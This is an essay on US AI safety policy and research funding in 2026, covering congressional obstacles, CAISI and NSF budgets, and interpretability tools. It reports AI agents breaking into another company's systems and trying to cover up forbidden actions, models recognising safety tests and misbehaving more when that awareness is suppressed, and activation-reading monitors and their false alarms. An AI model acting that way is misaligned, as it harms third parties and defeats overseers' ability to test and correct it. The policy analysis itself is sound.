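By the end, the experts were more sceptical that most categories were feasible. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggested concentrating on steps that don't require comprehensive federal measures, such as legal safe harbours, which protect researchers from being sued for looking for faults in a company's model.

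The experts were judging both whether a measure was desirable and whether it was feasible, and judging feasibility is partly a prediction about politics. They could rate an audit law unpromising because they thought it would never pass, even if it would prevent disasters, so this result doesn't show that audits don't work. The prediction can also become self-fulfilling if legislators stop proposing audit laws because experts don't expect them to pass.

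The study's age is a more serious limitation. RAND published it in March 2026, but the experts answered more than a year earlier, before SB 53 became law and before hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked another company. Illinois has since made audits compulsory for some developers, so at least one state found them feasible. The experts' forecast about the federal government has proved more accurate. The study had only 24 participants, so its results are most useful as a record of what informed people thought in early 2025. Repeating the study would now be more useful than analysing the old results further.

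### Why concern has seldom become federal law

A Quinnipiac poll found that 91% of Americans thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, Newsweek reported in December 2026. But "guardrails" can mean anything from a published plan to a ban, so the poll is weak evidence of support for any particular bill. The term is also broad enough that members of Congress can tell voters they support guardrails without voting for any AI safety bill.

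A bill first has to get through committee. The House sent the FRONTIER Act to both the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July, according to LegiScan. A chair who dislikes a bill can leave it off the agenda, and two committees may want different changes. Broad bills are harder to get through. The June draft ran to 269 pages. It included a clause to write CAISI into law and, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, grants for teaching schoolchildren about AI. Extra provisions can attract supporters, but each one gives another committee or lobbyist a reason to object. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors seem to have recognised this when they introduced the part on frontier models separately. The proposed select committee on AI might help if it had the power to write bills.

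The Senate's time is scarce too. The Senate can pass a bill in minutes if nobody objects, but Cruz's objection in September stopped Mark Warner's attempt to do this. To overcome an objection, the majority leader has to use several days of the Senate's schedule and find 60 votes. Leaders usually save that time for spending bills, nominations and measures they are confident will pass. A bill can therefore wait indefinitely even if 58 of the 100 senators support it.

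Party leaders can also prevent a vote in the House. In September Hawley and Blumenthal asked congressional leaders to bring up their bill, writing that Congress "cannot delay legislating to address frontier AI risks much longer". Speaker Mike Johnson had signalled that the House would do nothing on AI before a six-week recess that ran past the election, and said Congress should "not smother American innovation". Several legislators, including the sponsors of the kill switch bill and the FRONTIER Act, had bills ready but couldn't schedule votes on them.

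Johnson had little reason to defy the White House, which had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). On 14 September Trump described the idea of AI destroying humanity as a "HOAX". Two weeks later, he announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to safety values, which he called "morally binding". Courts cannot enforce a moral commitment, but legislators reluctant to pass a law can cite it as an alternative.

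Those who do want a federal law disagree about preemption, or whether it should override state laws. Safety groups and many Democrats oppose a bill that does, and much of the industry and many Republicans oppose one that doesn't. Neither side has to compromise while it prefers the status quo to the other side's bill. Without a federal deal, supporters of strong state laws can keep those laws, and companies that dislike them still face no mandatory federal testing.

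Solender notes that Congress has passed large bipartisan bills after crises, including $1.2 trillion of infrastructure spending in 2021 and a gun safety law in 2022. But the infrastructure money reached almost every district, and legislators had argued about gun laws for decades before they compromised. An AI safety law mostly imposes costs, and its benefit is preventing a disaster. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed members of both parties, but it killed nobody, and no district needed rebuilding afterwards.

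The Democratic victories in November 2026 will change who controls the agenda but won't remove the other obstacles. With about 255 House seats, Democrats can pass a bill there on their own if they stay united. With 54 Senate seats, they would need six Republicans to reach 60 votes. If Trump vetoed the bill, they would need two-thirds of each chamber to override him, or 13 Republican senators and about 35 Republican representatives if everyone votes. Sponsors could instead attach a safety rule to a bill that Trump needs, such as the yearly defence bill, as supporters of preemption tried to do with their own proposal in 2025.

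## The case for and against public money for safety research

Research funding can win over legislators who would never agree on a safety law, because it bans no product and doesn't require them to settle how likely a catastrophe is. At the House Oversight roundtable in April 2026, Robert Atkinson told members that he didn't think AI would kill us, then urged the federal government to "seriously fund AI safety research". "We need to know a lot more about how the models work," he added, according to the Office of Rep. Dave Min. A factory owner who wants to rely on AI needs that knowledge as much as someone who fears it does.

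Others support research because of China. In May 2025 John Moolenaar, the Michigan Republican who chaired the House select committee on China, and Raja Krishnamoorthi, its senior Democrat, asked the Commerce Department to expand the role of the AI Safety Institute, which soon became CAISI. They said the United States needed to understand and predict China's progress in AI for national security (House China Committee, 2025).

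People who disagree about a danger can still agree to study it, because the findings might change their votes. Suppose a safety rule would cost $2 billion a year. If the danger is real, the rule will prevent losses averaging $20 billion a year, and if it isn't, the rule will prevent nothing. One legislator thinks there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. She expects the rule to prevent $1 billion in losses a year, so she votes no. Her colleague puts the chance at 30%, expects the rule to prevent $6 billion a year, and votes yes. The table shows what each would expect the country to gain in one year, with and without a study that established before the vote whether the danger was real.

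| | Member who says 5% | Member who says 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain without the study | $0 | $4 billion |
| Average gain with the study | $0.9 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Value of the study | $0.9 billion | $1.4 billion |

The study is valuable to the first member because it might show that she should vote yes, and to the second because it might save the cost of a useless rule. Real research rarely gives such a clear answer. If the study had a one in ten chance of settling the matter, it would be worth about $90 million to her and $140 million to him. It would be worth nothing to a member who is already certain or who will vote with the party whatever the study finds.

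### Work that companies leave undone

AI companies have far more money for AI research than the government does, so supporters of public funding have to explain what it would add. Caleb Watney, a co-founder of the Institute for Progress, answered in testimony to two House Science subcommittees that the kind of research matters as well as the amount (Watney, 2023, *Where Can Federal AI R&D Funding Go the Furthest?*). He argued that companies naturally spend less time on a general understanding of how models make decisions than on finding commercial uses for them.

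One reason for public funding is that rivals can often use a safety method without paying for it. Suppose a way of detecting hidden faults in models would cost $50 million to develop and would save each of five companies $20 million. Together they would save $100 million, but none would spend $50 million to save $20 million. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen found a similar gap in ordinary research, estimating in 2013 that American companies' research was worth at least twice as much to society as to the companies that paid for it.

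But AI companies fund and publish a good deal of safety research, partly because they want their products to work. If the government funds a project that Google would have carried out anyway, the only effect is to save Google money. So the argument supports paying for research that companies neglect, which someone has to identify. Watney's evidence was that models' abilities had grown rapidly without equivalent progress in robustness, interpretability, fairness and security. That could be because companies neglected those problems or because the problems are harder.

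Public money can also pay for tests that AI companies don't control. Watney told the subcommittees that companies can pick the tests that make their models look good, or invent new ones. He suggested copying the facial recognition tests run by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI. NIST tests companies' algorithms on the same tasks and publishes the scores. In 2019 those tests showed that many algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces far more often than white ones, in some cases 10 to 100 times as often, a flaw that a company had little reason to advertise in its own product.

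*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, states that AI safety claims still rely "entirely" on tests that companies produce or on outside testers that companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, since Britain's AI Security Institute tests models and publishes some of the results. But the claim is close to true in the United States, where a buyer comparing the safety of two models has little other evidence.

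University researchers could do some of this independent work, but they often lack the computing power and access to the models. One recent interpretability method, for example, requires researchers to train two copies of a model to read its internal activity, so the computing needed rises with the model's size. Watney supported a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics computing that only large companies can now afford. Computing alone wouldn't let them inspect private models, so he also wanted federal agencies to work out how companies could share models safely. Academics can already study models that anyone may download, but the newest dangers tend to appear first in private ones.

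### What each proposal would buy

The Federation of American Scientists memo *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, written by a fellow in AI safety policy, covers a narrower subject than Watney's testimony but gives more detail on how the government might spend the money.

| Proposed by | Proposal | What it would buy |
|---|---|---|
| Watney | Map the inner workings of advanced models | Explanations of decisions in medicine, finance or criminal justice |
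| Watney | Defensive cybersecurity | Encryption for model weights, and AI that finds and repairs software flaws |
| Watney | Better tests | Scores that let the public compare models |
| Watney | Privacy research | Models that learn from medical records without direct access to them |
| Federation of American Scientists | Grants, prizes, tax credits and promises to buy | New interpretability methods |
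| Federation of American Scientists | Research agreements with companies and specialist groups | Attacks on AI systems meant for sensitive uses, followed by repairs |
| Federation of American Scientists | A preference for interpretable AI in government purchasing | A reason for companies to build models that people can inspect |

Watney wanted the mapping effort to match the scale of the Human Genome Project, though he admitted the analogy wasn't perfect. The human genome has about three billion letters, and everyone's is nearly the same, so scientists knew what they were looking for and how much was left. There is no agreement on what a complete map of an AI model would contain, and companies replace their best models every few months. A map of one model would be useful mainly if the method for making it also worked on the next one.

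The security research has a clearer goal. In August 2023 Dario Amodei admitted that if a foreign state made stealing Anthropic's model weights its top priority, it would succeed. Confidential computing can keep the weights encrypted even while the model runs, but Watney described it as immature and usually very inefficient. If research made it efficient, legislators could require stronger protection without slowing companies much.

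A promise to buy has an advantage for sceptical legislators, because the government pays only if someone produces a tool that meets its specification. But officials must be able to write that specification. The purchasing preference has the same difficulty, since it requires ranking models by how interpretable they are. The Federation concedes that such a ranking is currently hard to make and that developing standard measures might be premature.

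The memo's main economic argument is that reliable AI will be adopted sooner. It cites a bipartisan national commission on AI, which warned in 2021 that if systems often failed in unpredictable ways, leaders wouldn't adopt them, operators wouldn't use them and Congress wouldn't fund them. The argument is most convincing for weapons, hospitals and power grids, where one strange failure can kill people, and weaker for everyday products. More than a billion people use AI although nobody can fully explain how it works, and Will Rinehart's evidence to the Senate suggested that most businesses are held back more by staff training and reorganisation.

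Both proposals come from organisations that exist to promote research or science policy, and Watney's organisation had just signed a partnership with the National Science Foundation, which would probably distribute some of the money. These interests are a reason to check any estimate of success, but neither proposal gives one. The Federation acknowledges that research "is never guaranteed to lead to desired outcomes".

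### What interpretability could give a regulator

A model turns each piece of text into long lists of numbers, called activations, and changes them step by step until it produces an answer. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers represent. Amodei recalled in an essay that for decades the conventional wisdom was that this couldn't be done. Early researchers often found parts of a network that seemed to do several unrelated jobs. For example, one unit in an image model responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

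In May 2026 Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, described a tool that turns activations into ordinary sentences. It works in three steps:

1. One copy of the model learns to describe a list of activations in words.
2. Another copy sees only the description and tries to reproduce the original numbers.
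3. Training rewards the pair when the reproduced numbers are close to the originals, so a description that leaves out too much scores badly.

Anthropic used the tool to examine its model Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases in which the model's internal activity showed that it was treating a situation as a test, although it hadn't written that it was. An examiner could similarly use the tool to see whether a model had recognised a safety test. The possibility that models recognise such tests was one of Daniel Kokotajlo's reasons for distrusting good results.

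After an accident, investigators could use interpretability tools to look for what led the model to act as it did. They could then tell the company to fix that cause instead of just blocking the behaviour that made the news. While a model is in use, a monitor that reads its activations might catch a plan that never appears in its written reasoning. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a research review, listed such real-time monitoring as unsolved, but by December 2026 Anthropic was running monitors based on these tools on its own products.

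The tools still can't certify that a model is safe. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that their training rewards descriptions for helping to reproduce the numbers, not directly for being true. A description could sound sensible and still be partly wrong, so they checked their findings with other methods. A search may also find no harmful goal because the tool missed it. A regulator would need to know how often that happens, and nobody can yet give a figure that would hold for the next model.

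False alarms also matter. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of an agent's dangerous actions and wrongly flags 1% of its harmless ones. If 100 out of a million actions are dangerous, the monitor will raise 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred will be real. A company could send all of them for a second check, but an official who shut down a model after a single alarm would nearly always be making a mistake.

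### Anthropic changes its research plan

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from its long-term goal of fully explaining how models work. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) wrote that the team now focuses on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain a model completely, but was having more success translating a model's internal activity into text.

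Jack Lindsey's team also had more urgent work. Lindsey reported that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so monitors that read only the text could miss more. AI systems had also attacked real people's computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find out why. But the team doesn't consider the new tools reliable enough to be the main defence.

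Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In a talk on the decision, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda gave the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often seemed to recognise Anthropic's safety tests. Anthropic's researchers found activity associated with being tested, turned it down and saw the model misbehave more often. They used a fairly simple comparison of the model's activity in different situations and didn't need a nearly complete map of the model.

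These decisions can support public funding or count against it. If companies are leaving the long-term work because they need results within 18 months, as Watney's argument implies they would, the government could take it over. But the people who left that work were among the best in the field and knew its difficulties well. They may have concluded that full explanation was a bad investment for anyone. If so, a public project on the scale of the Human Genome Project would spend a great deal on an approach its former leaders no longer favour.

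Some researchers are more hopeful. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence. He found almost no understandable units in the last layer of a well-known image model, but after ordinary improvements to the model's design, 99% to 100% of the units were easy to interpret. He believes researchers can now understand most units in models with up to trillions of parameters. He works for Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, and he calls the essay a working hypothesis. Researchers who understood most units individually would also still need to work out what the units will do together.

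Congress could pay for both short-term tools and several smaller long-term projects without deciding who is right, then judge them all by the same test. One team would secretly train a fault into a model, and the others would try to find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a test like this and found that AI agents using their tool did better than agents using other methods. Legislators can understand the result of such a test without following the mathematics behind the methods.

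### Should rich companies pay?

Legislators may reasonably ask why a nurse's taxes should pay to make a trillion-dollar company's product safe. That objection is hard to answer when the research concerns one company's model. OpenAI can pay to find out why its agents broke into another company, just as a carmaker pays to find out why its brakes fail. The case for public money is stronger when the results would help everybody, or when the company shouldn't control them.

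Companies can still fund the work without controlling it. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a federal clearinghouse that would collect fees from the industry, set standards for auditors and assign them to companies. Auditors would not need to please the companies they examined to get more work. But the fee would be optional, so a company that expected a bad result could stay out. Legislators could make the fee compulsory, though the industry would oppose it as a tax.

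Voluntary contributions have been small. In 2023 OpenAI started a $1 million grant programme for defensive cybersecurity, which Watney considered orders of magnitude too small to influence research. He suggested that the government could combine its own money with contributions from companies and foundations.

Money for AI safety may also come at the expense of other science. In July 2026, the White House's senior science adviser said that overall federal research funding would fall in 2027 (Kovac, 2026, *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*). If the science budget is shrinking, a new grant for interpretability might replace one for cancer research. Paying for safety research with a compulsory fee on AI companies would avoid that.

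### When safety research speeds up AI

Research intended to make AI safer can also make it more capable, or at least easier to sell. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, showed that people could train an AI system by choosing which of two behaviours they preferred. Companies later used the method to turn language models into helpful chatbots such as ChatGPT.

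Interpretability may have similar effects. The Federation of American Scientists expects it to help developers correct outdated facts in a model, or remove dangerous knowledge, without making the model worse at other tasks. The Federation presents this as a benefit, and a legislator who wants economic growth will agree, but one who thinks AI is already advancing too fast may see a reason to vote against the grant.

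Greater reliability can increase the total number of accidents. Suppose research halves the rate at which a medical agent makes dangerous mistakes, and hospitals respond by using it for three times as many patients. Dangerous mistakes would then rise by half. Patients may still be better off, because doctors make dangerous mistakes too, but the argument that research speeds adoption doesn't automatically support the argument that it improves safety.

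Legislators worried that safety research could also speed up AI development can favour work that gives little help to someone building a stronger model. Better encryption for model weights and tests of whether a model can help make bioweapons are fairly clear examples. Interpretability is a harder case because the same insight could help researchers find a model's hidden goal or help a developer train the next model more cheaply. Companies are already doing this research, so refusing public money wouldn't prevent the second outcome and would leave most of the people who understand the work at those companies.

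### The Science Committee's letter of December 2023

On 14 December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee and its subcommittees, three from each party, wrote to NIST about its new AI Safety Institute. They supported its work but worried about the quality of the research it was about to fund. According to *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee, 2023), they wrote that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and had not been improved by expert criticism. Researchers also disagreed about basic definitions. The members said the work "should not be rushed at the expense of doing it right" and wanted grants to meet the same standards as other federal science.

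The letter followed a briefing on 2 November where NIST told staff it planned to fund two outside groups without any apparent competition, according to a committee spokesperson. NIST didn't mention the plan at a public session later that month or at another staff briefing in December. The letter named neither group. *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identified one as RAND, citing two people who spoke anonymously. RAND didn't respond to questions, and NIST said it had made no decisions and was exploring a competitive process.

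In a footnote, the House members cited a RAND report on AI and biological weapons as an example of research that hadn't gone through academic peer review. They also wanted to avoid funding work that used invalid methods or that companies kept secret, according to Nextgov's *House lawmakers press for transparency in NIST's new AI grant funding* (2023).

Their complaint about standards is still partly justified. Anthropic published both Lindsey's update and the paper on translating activations on its own website, and Cammarata calls his work an "informal research essay". Peer review would catch some mistakes, but it can take a year, by which time the model may be obsolete. Funders could instead require researchers to release what others need to repeat the work. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published their code and versions of their tool for models that anyone can download, though outsiders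 still can't repeat the tests on Claude.

Weak standards are a reason to attach conditions to the money, and at least three of the signatories seem to have agreed. Two months later, Haley Stevens, Jay Obernolte and Zoe Lofgren asked appropriators for an extra $10 million for the same institute, according to the Office of Rep. Haley Stevens' *Stevens and Obernolte Request Additional $10 Million to Secure U.S. AI Leadership* (2024). In June 2026, the Science Committee approved Obernolte's bill to write the testing centre into law, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported.

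### Who influences the funders

The dispute over RAND was also about who decides which dangers matter. RAND had received more than $15 million that year from Open Philanthropy for work on AI and biosecurity, and its senior staff had contributed heavily to President Biden's executive order on AI. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, was associated with effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put a lot of money into preventing catastrophes. Critics feared that the movement's supporters would steer public money towards distant risks.

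Rumman Chowdhury, a co-founder of the non-profit Humane Intelligence, thought the letter showed that Congress was beginning to notice how scientific language can conceal political views. Whoever chooses what to measure partly decides what governments will regulate. If an agency funds ten tests for bioweapons and none for biased hiring, legislators will soon have much better evidence about bioweapons than about bias, and may wrongly conclude that bias matters less.

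If NIST had excluded every group funded by Open Philanthropy, it would have lost many of the people who had studied the subject. An open competition would have let other groups apply and made NIST explain its choice. Public money could also reduce the field's reliance on a few donors and companies, provided the government didn't pay the same groups to continue the same work.

Government funders can have political interests of their own. In the autumn of 2026 the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and that the White House had recently asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing the news site The Information, reported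 that the administration also planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Some people thought this could bring the centre more money and attention, while critics feared that officials would soften its findings to please the industry.

Legislators who pay for tests to get independent facts gain little if they never see the results. They could make publication a legal condition of the funding, with exceptions for details that would help an attacker. They could also divide the money among several agencies and universities, so that no single official could suppress an unwelcome finding. But if they divided it too finely, small university teams couldn't afford to study the largest models.

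### Research in place of rules

Members of Congress can vote for research to avoid voting on regulation. They can tell worried constituents that Congress is studying the problem, and companies have little reason to object to research that doesn't restrict their products. But voters expect Congress to protect them, as Spencer Overton told members at the roundtable, and a research grant doesn't do that if an AI agent attacks a hospital before the results arrive.

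Watney replied that "governance is downstream of technological feasibility", meaning that legislators can only set standards that engineers know how to meet. A law requiring companies to read a model's internal activity will achieve nothing if no one can do so reliably. Better tools would also ease some trade-offs, because a company that can protect its weights cheaply has less reason to resist a security rule.

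Legislators can also regulate before the research is done. In 1970 Congress required new cars to cut their main pollutants by about 90% within roughly five years, before carmakers had a proven way to do it. The law gave companies a strong reason to do the research. Officials and Congress later extended the deadlines, but most new American cars had catalytic converters by the 1975 model year. This approach is riskier for interpretability because engineers in 1970 could measure exhaust emissions, while nobody yet has an equally good measure of whether a model's goals are safe.

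Many of the rules before Congress require no new technology. A company can already report incidents, protect whistleblowers and keep its agents' records. For rules that depend on better tools, legislators could put a deadline in the research bill. The bill might give CAISI two years to report how many planted faults the best monitors find, how many false alarms they raise and what they cost to run. It might then require the committees to hold a hearing on whether to make such monitors compulsory.

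## How much to spend, and through which agency

Legislators who decide to fund safety research still have to choose an amount and an agency. Congress then authorizes a programme and appropriates money for it, and the agency must plan how to spend that money before it can hire staff or award grants. Each of these stages can reduce or delay the funding.

### How $10 million reaches CAISI

CAISI, the federal centre that tests advanced AI models, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress didn't finish the 2026 appropriation until January, although the fiscal year had started in October.

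Congress directed NIST, which houses CAISI, to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement. Of this, "up to" $10 million was for CAISI, as quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations Tech Funding in Commerce Justice and Science Bill*. Congress therefore guaranteed money for NIST's AI work in general, but set only a maximum for CAISI, with no minimum.

NIST then had to give Congress a spending plan, according to *NIST secures boosted $1.85B budget request under appropriations agreement* (Strategic Partnerships). A timeline in *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) shows that the executive branch reviews the plan first. If that review ends in April, NIST has less than half of the fiscal year left to recruit people and sign contracts.

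Budgets also respond slowly to events. President Trump sent Congress his 2027 request in April 2026, three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Officials can first account for the break-in in the regular request for fiscal 2028, which starts in October 2027. Congress can act sooner by adding money to the 2027 bill.

### Obernolte's bill and the $100 million amendment

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to write CAISI into law. The bill would authorize $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that amount "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but he withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the centre needed. The chairman, Brian Babin, a Texas Republican, also favoured a higher figure but didn't want the amount to endanger the bill, Roll Call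 reported. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat, said she would have supported the amendment.

The committee agreed to give CAISI more work but left the decision on funding for later. According to House Science Committee Republicans, members approved three amendments by voice vote, covering standards for AI agents, interpretability research and the study of AI systems that carry out AI research.

An authorization can hold spending down as well as encourage it. The administration had already requested $27 million for CAISI in 2027, $7 million more than the bill would authorize. House rules let a member object to an appropriation above the authorized level. The House often waives such objections, but CAISI's opponents could still use the bill's figure, which was meant to help the center, to argue for cutting the request.

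The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would also let the centre pay no more than 15 technical experts outside the normal federal pay rules. Obernolte offered to lift that limit too, but withdrew the offer for the same reason. The centre could hire other staff on ordinary government pay, but AI companies pay people with these skills far more.

The House does not appear to have voted on the bill by early December, and it will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first. The same committee approved a similar bill by Obernolte and Ted Lieu in 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Nine AI Bills Pass US House Science, Space and Technology Committee*, but that bill never became law. CAISI can continue without the bill as long as Congress keeps appropriating money, though a law would make it harder for an administration to close the centre.

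### Where the 2027 budget stands

The table compares CAISI with the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research in computing.

| | CAISI | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriation for 2026 | Up to $10 million | $8.75 billion |
| Authorization for 2027 | $20 million, if Obernolte's bill passes | $18.9 billion |
| President's request for 2027 | $27 million | $4.0 billion |
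| House appropriators' bill | Part of NIST's total | $7.0 billion |
| Senate appropriators' bill | Part of NIST's total | $8.8 billion |

A 2022 law that many members voted for as a major investment in science authorizes $18.9 billion for NSF. The president's request is 79% below that amount, and the Senate's figure is less than half of it. Members who voted for the authorization could tell universities that they supported the full amount, although no one planned to provide that much.

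The CAISI request would more than double the centre's budget. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee briefing for a July hearing, splits most of the increase between evaluating American and foreign systems ($11 million) and research and published evaluations of frontier models ($5 million). The request would also help pay for 34 new AI posts at NIST. Gates and Szakal give the new total as $28 million instead of $27 million, probably because they include a routine adjustment of about $1 million.

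But the administration wanted to cut NIST as a whole by more than half. Much of that cut came from removing local projects that members of Congress had added, but NIST's laboratories would also fall from $844 million to $729 million. The House bill would give them $725 million. CAISI relies on those laboratories for measurement research and standards, and it could gain staff while they lose some.

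The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its version on 12 November. The committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, lists $1.1 billion for NIST without a separate figure for CAISI. The two chambers have not yet agreed, so agencies are operating under a stopgap law that expires on 11 December, according to the Stand Up for Science Foundation's *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*. Stopgap laws usually continue the previous year's funding and forbid new programmes. CAISI therefore began the fiscal year with roughly $830,000 a month, regardless of what members had said about its importance since July.

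Support for a larger budget extends well beyond safety groups. In the *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other organisations asked House appropriators to give NIST and CAISI more money. The signatories included the Software & Information Industry Association, whose Paul Lekas had criticised California's SB 53. They did not suggest an amount, which probably made it easier for so many groups to sign.

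### The $32 billion target

In May 2024, a roadmap from Chuck Schumer's group of senators called for spending at least $32 billion a year on AI research and development outside defence, as soon as possible. This is the largest figure in the debate, but it has little to do with safety. The senators took the number from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which proposed in 2021 that Congress start at $2 billion and double the amount every year until it reached $32 billion in fiscal 2026.

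When the roadmap appeared, federal agencies outside defence were spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research. Fiscal 2026 has now ended, and Congress has not passed the tenfold increase needed to reach the roadmap's target. NSF's entire 2026 budget, which also pays for telescopes, Antarctic stations and school science programmes, is little more than a quarter of that target.

The roadmap's $32 billion target included money for computer chips, robotics, data for training AI and new uses of AI in science, as well as testing and research on trustworthy AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, found in 2024 that about 2% of AI research papers concerned safety. If Congress had divided the $32 billion in the same proportion, safety would have received about $640 million. That is 64 times CAISI's budget, but a legislator who voted for the full amount to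 prevent a catastrophe would mostly have been funding other work.

Safety research is hard to separate from other research. One agency may count a project that makes a medical model more accurate as safety research, while another counts it as health research. Appropriators can avoid some of this confusion by defining safety research and giving it its own line in the budget. Researchers would then have a reason to describe their existing work as safety research, so someone would have to check proposals against the definition.

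### Five billion dollars for AI in science

Michael Kratsios, the White House's senior science adviser, appeared before the House Science Committee on 22 July 2026, a day after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Obernolte told him that CAISI would probably need close to $100 million a year. Kratsios agreed that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources" but did not endorse the figure. He said the government struggled to recruit people who could earn much more in industry, and hoped to bring them in for short "tours of duty".

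At the same hearing, Kratsios announced $5 billion to promote AI in science. Kovac reported that the money would come from agencies such as NSF and NASA and would pay for research awards, data and facilities. It would support the Genesis Mission, a programme that Trump launched in November 2025 to double the productivity of American research within a decade. A biologist who uses an AI model to design a drug could receive some of the money without learning anything about whether the model is safe. The agencies must fund this from their own budgets, so the $5 billion may partly replace other research.

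Committee members asked about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants, about 11% of the agency's 2026 budget, that the administration had held up. Kratsios said he wasn't aware of the details and that NSF needed to be "more deliberative" about what it funded. An appropriation lets an agency spend money, but a university can't pay a researcher until the agency awards the grant. If the grant arrives a year late, a doctoral student may already have taken a job elsewhere.

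Members also questioned a proposed rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which projects receive grants. Kratsios argued that fewer proposals now aimed at groundbreaking ideas. Reviewers can be too cautious, and a conventional panel might reject unusual safety research. But an appointee is less likely than an expert to spot a flawed method, and may be reluctant to fund a study that could embarrass the administration or a company it favours.

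The Stand Up for Science Foundation, which campaigns for research funding, prefers the Senate's 2027 bill because it and the accompanying report would require NSF to release funding opportunities on time and keep Congress better informed. The House version gives the agency more discretion. These conditions can matter as much as the budget. A programme that awards all of its $20 million on time may produce more research than one that has half of its $30 million frozen.

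### Matching the agency to the work

CAISI is best suited to testing new models before or soon after their release. Its staff can handle classified information, which they need to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and companies can share private models with them. Under Obernolte's bill, though, companies would take part voluntarily, the director would decide whether to publish each evaluation, and the centre would have no power to regulate. Nor could other officials regulate a company using information it had given the centre. These terms would encourage companies to cooperate, but CAISI could find a serious fault and have to rely on the company to fix it.

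NSF is suited to questions that may take years to answer, such as how to prove that a learning system will stay within set limits. Outside experts compare proposals, and the grants pay to train students who may later work at CAISI or in industry. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which began in 2023, offered about $20 million over two years, partly from the foundation Open Philanthropy. Applicants had to explain how they would show that a system remained safe in conditions its designers had not foreseen. At about $10 million a year, the programme equalled 1.5% of the $655 million NSF requested for AI in 2027, though NSF also pays for related work on security and reliability outside the programme.

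That $655 million would itself be a cut. NSF expects that under the president's budget it could fund only 7% of the proposals it receives across all subjects, down from 18%, according to the House Science Committee. If safety proposals succeeded at the same rate as others, many good researchers would stop applying, since a proposal can take weeks to write.

The best-known defence research agency is the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which has about $4 billion a year. Its managers set a technical goal, choose teams to pursue it and can stop paying those that fall behind. DARPA ran a two-year contest in which teams built AI systems to find and repair software flaws. It awarded the winner $4 million in August 2025, and most of the finalists released their systems for anyone to use. This approach works well when judges can recognise success, as they can with a repaired flaw.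 It is less suitable for finding out what a model's goals are, because researchers have not agreed on how to measure them. Defence agencies also have little reason to study chatbots that harm children, and may keep useful results secret.

The shared computing that Caleb Watney wanted for academics already exists as a pilot, the National AI Research Resource, which began in 2024. In June 2026, the Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve a bill that would make it permanent. A federal task force estimated in 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years, or more than $400 million a year. Researchers could also use it to study crop diseases or build more powerful models, so legislators who want it to support safety research would have to reserve some of the computing time for it.

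These agencies depend on one another. A university team might use an NSF grant to develop a way to detect hidden goals in AI models, try it on a large model using shared computers, and pass it to CAISI for use on private models. If CAISI got all the money, it could run more tests with today's methods, but those may not work on the next generation of models. If NSF got it all, researchers might develop better methods that government testers lacked the staff to use.

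### What Britain spends

Britain's AI Security Institute had a budget of about £66 million in 2025–26, or nearly $90 million. That is almost nine times CAISI's budget, though Britain's economy is about an eighth the size of America's. The government has set aside £240 million for the institute over the period covered by its 2025 spending review. This gives managers more certainty than those at an American agency have when Congress funds it for a few weeks at a time, and makes it easier to offer researchers jobs lasting several years.

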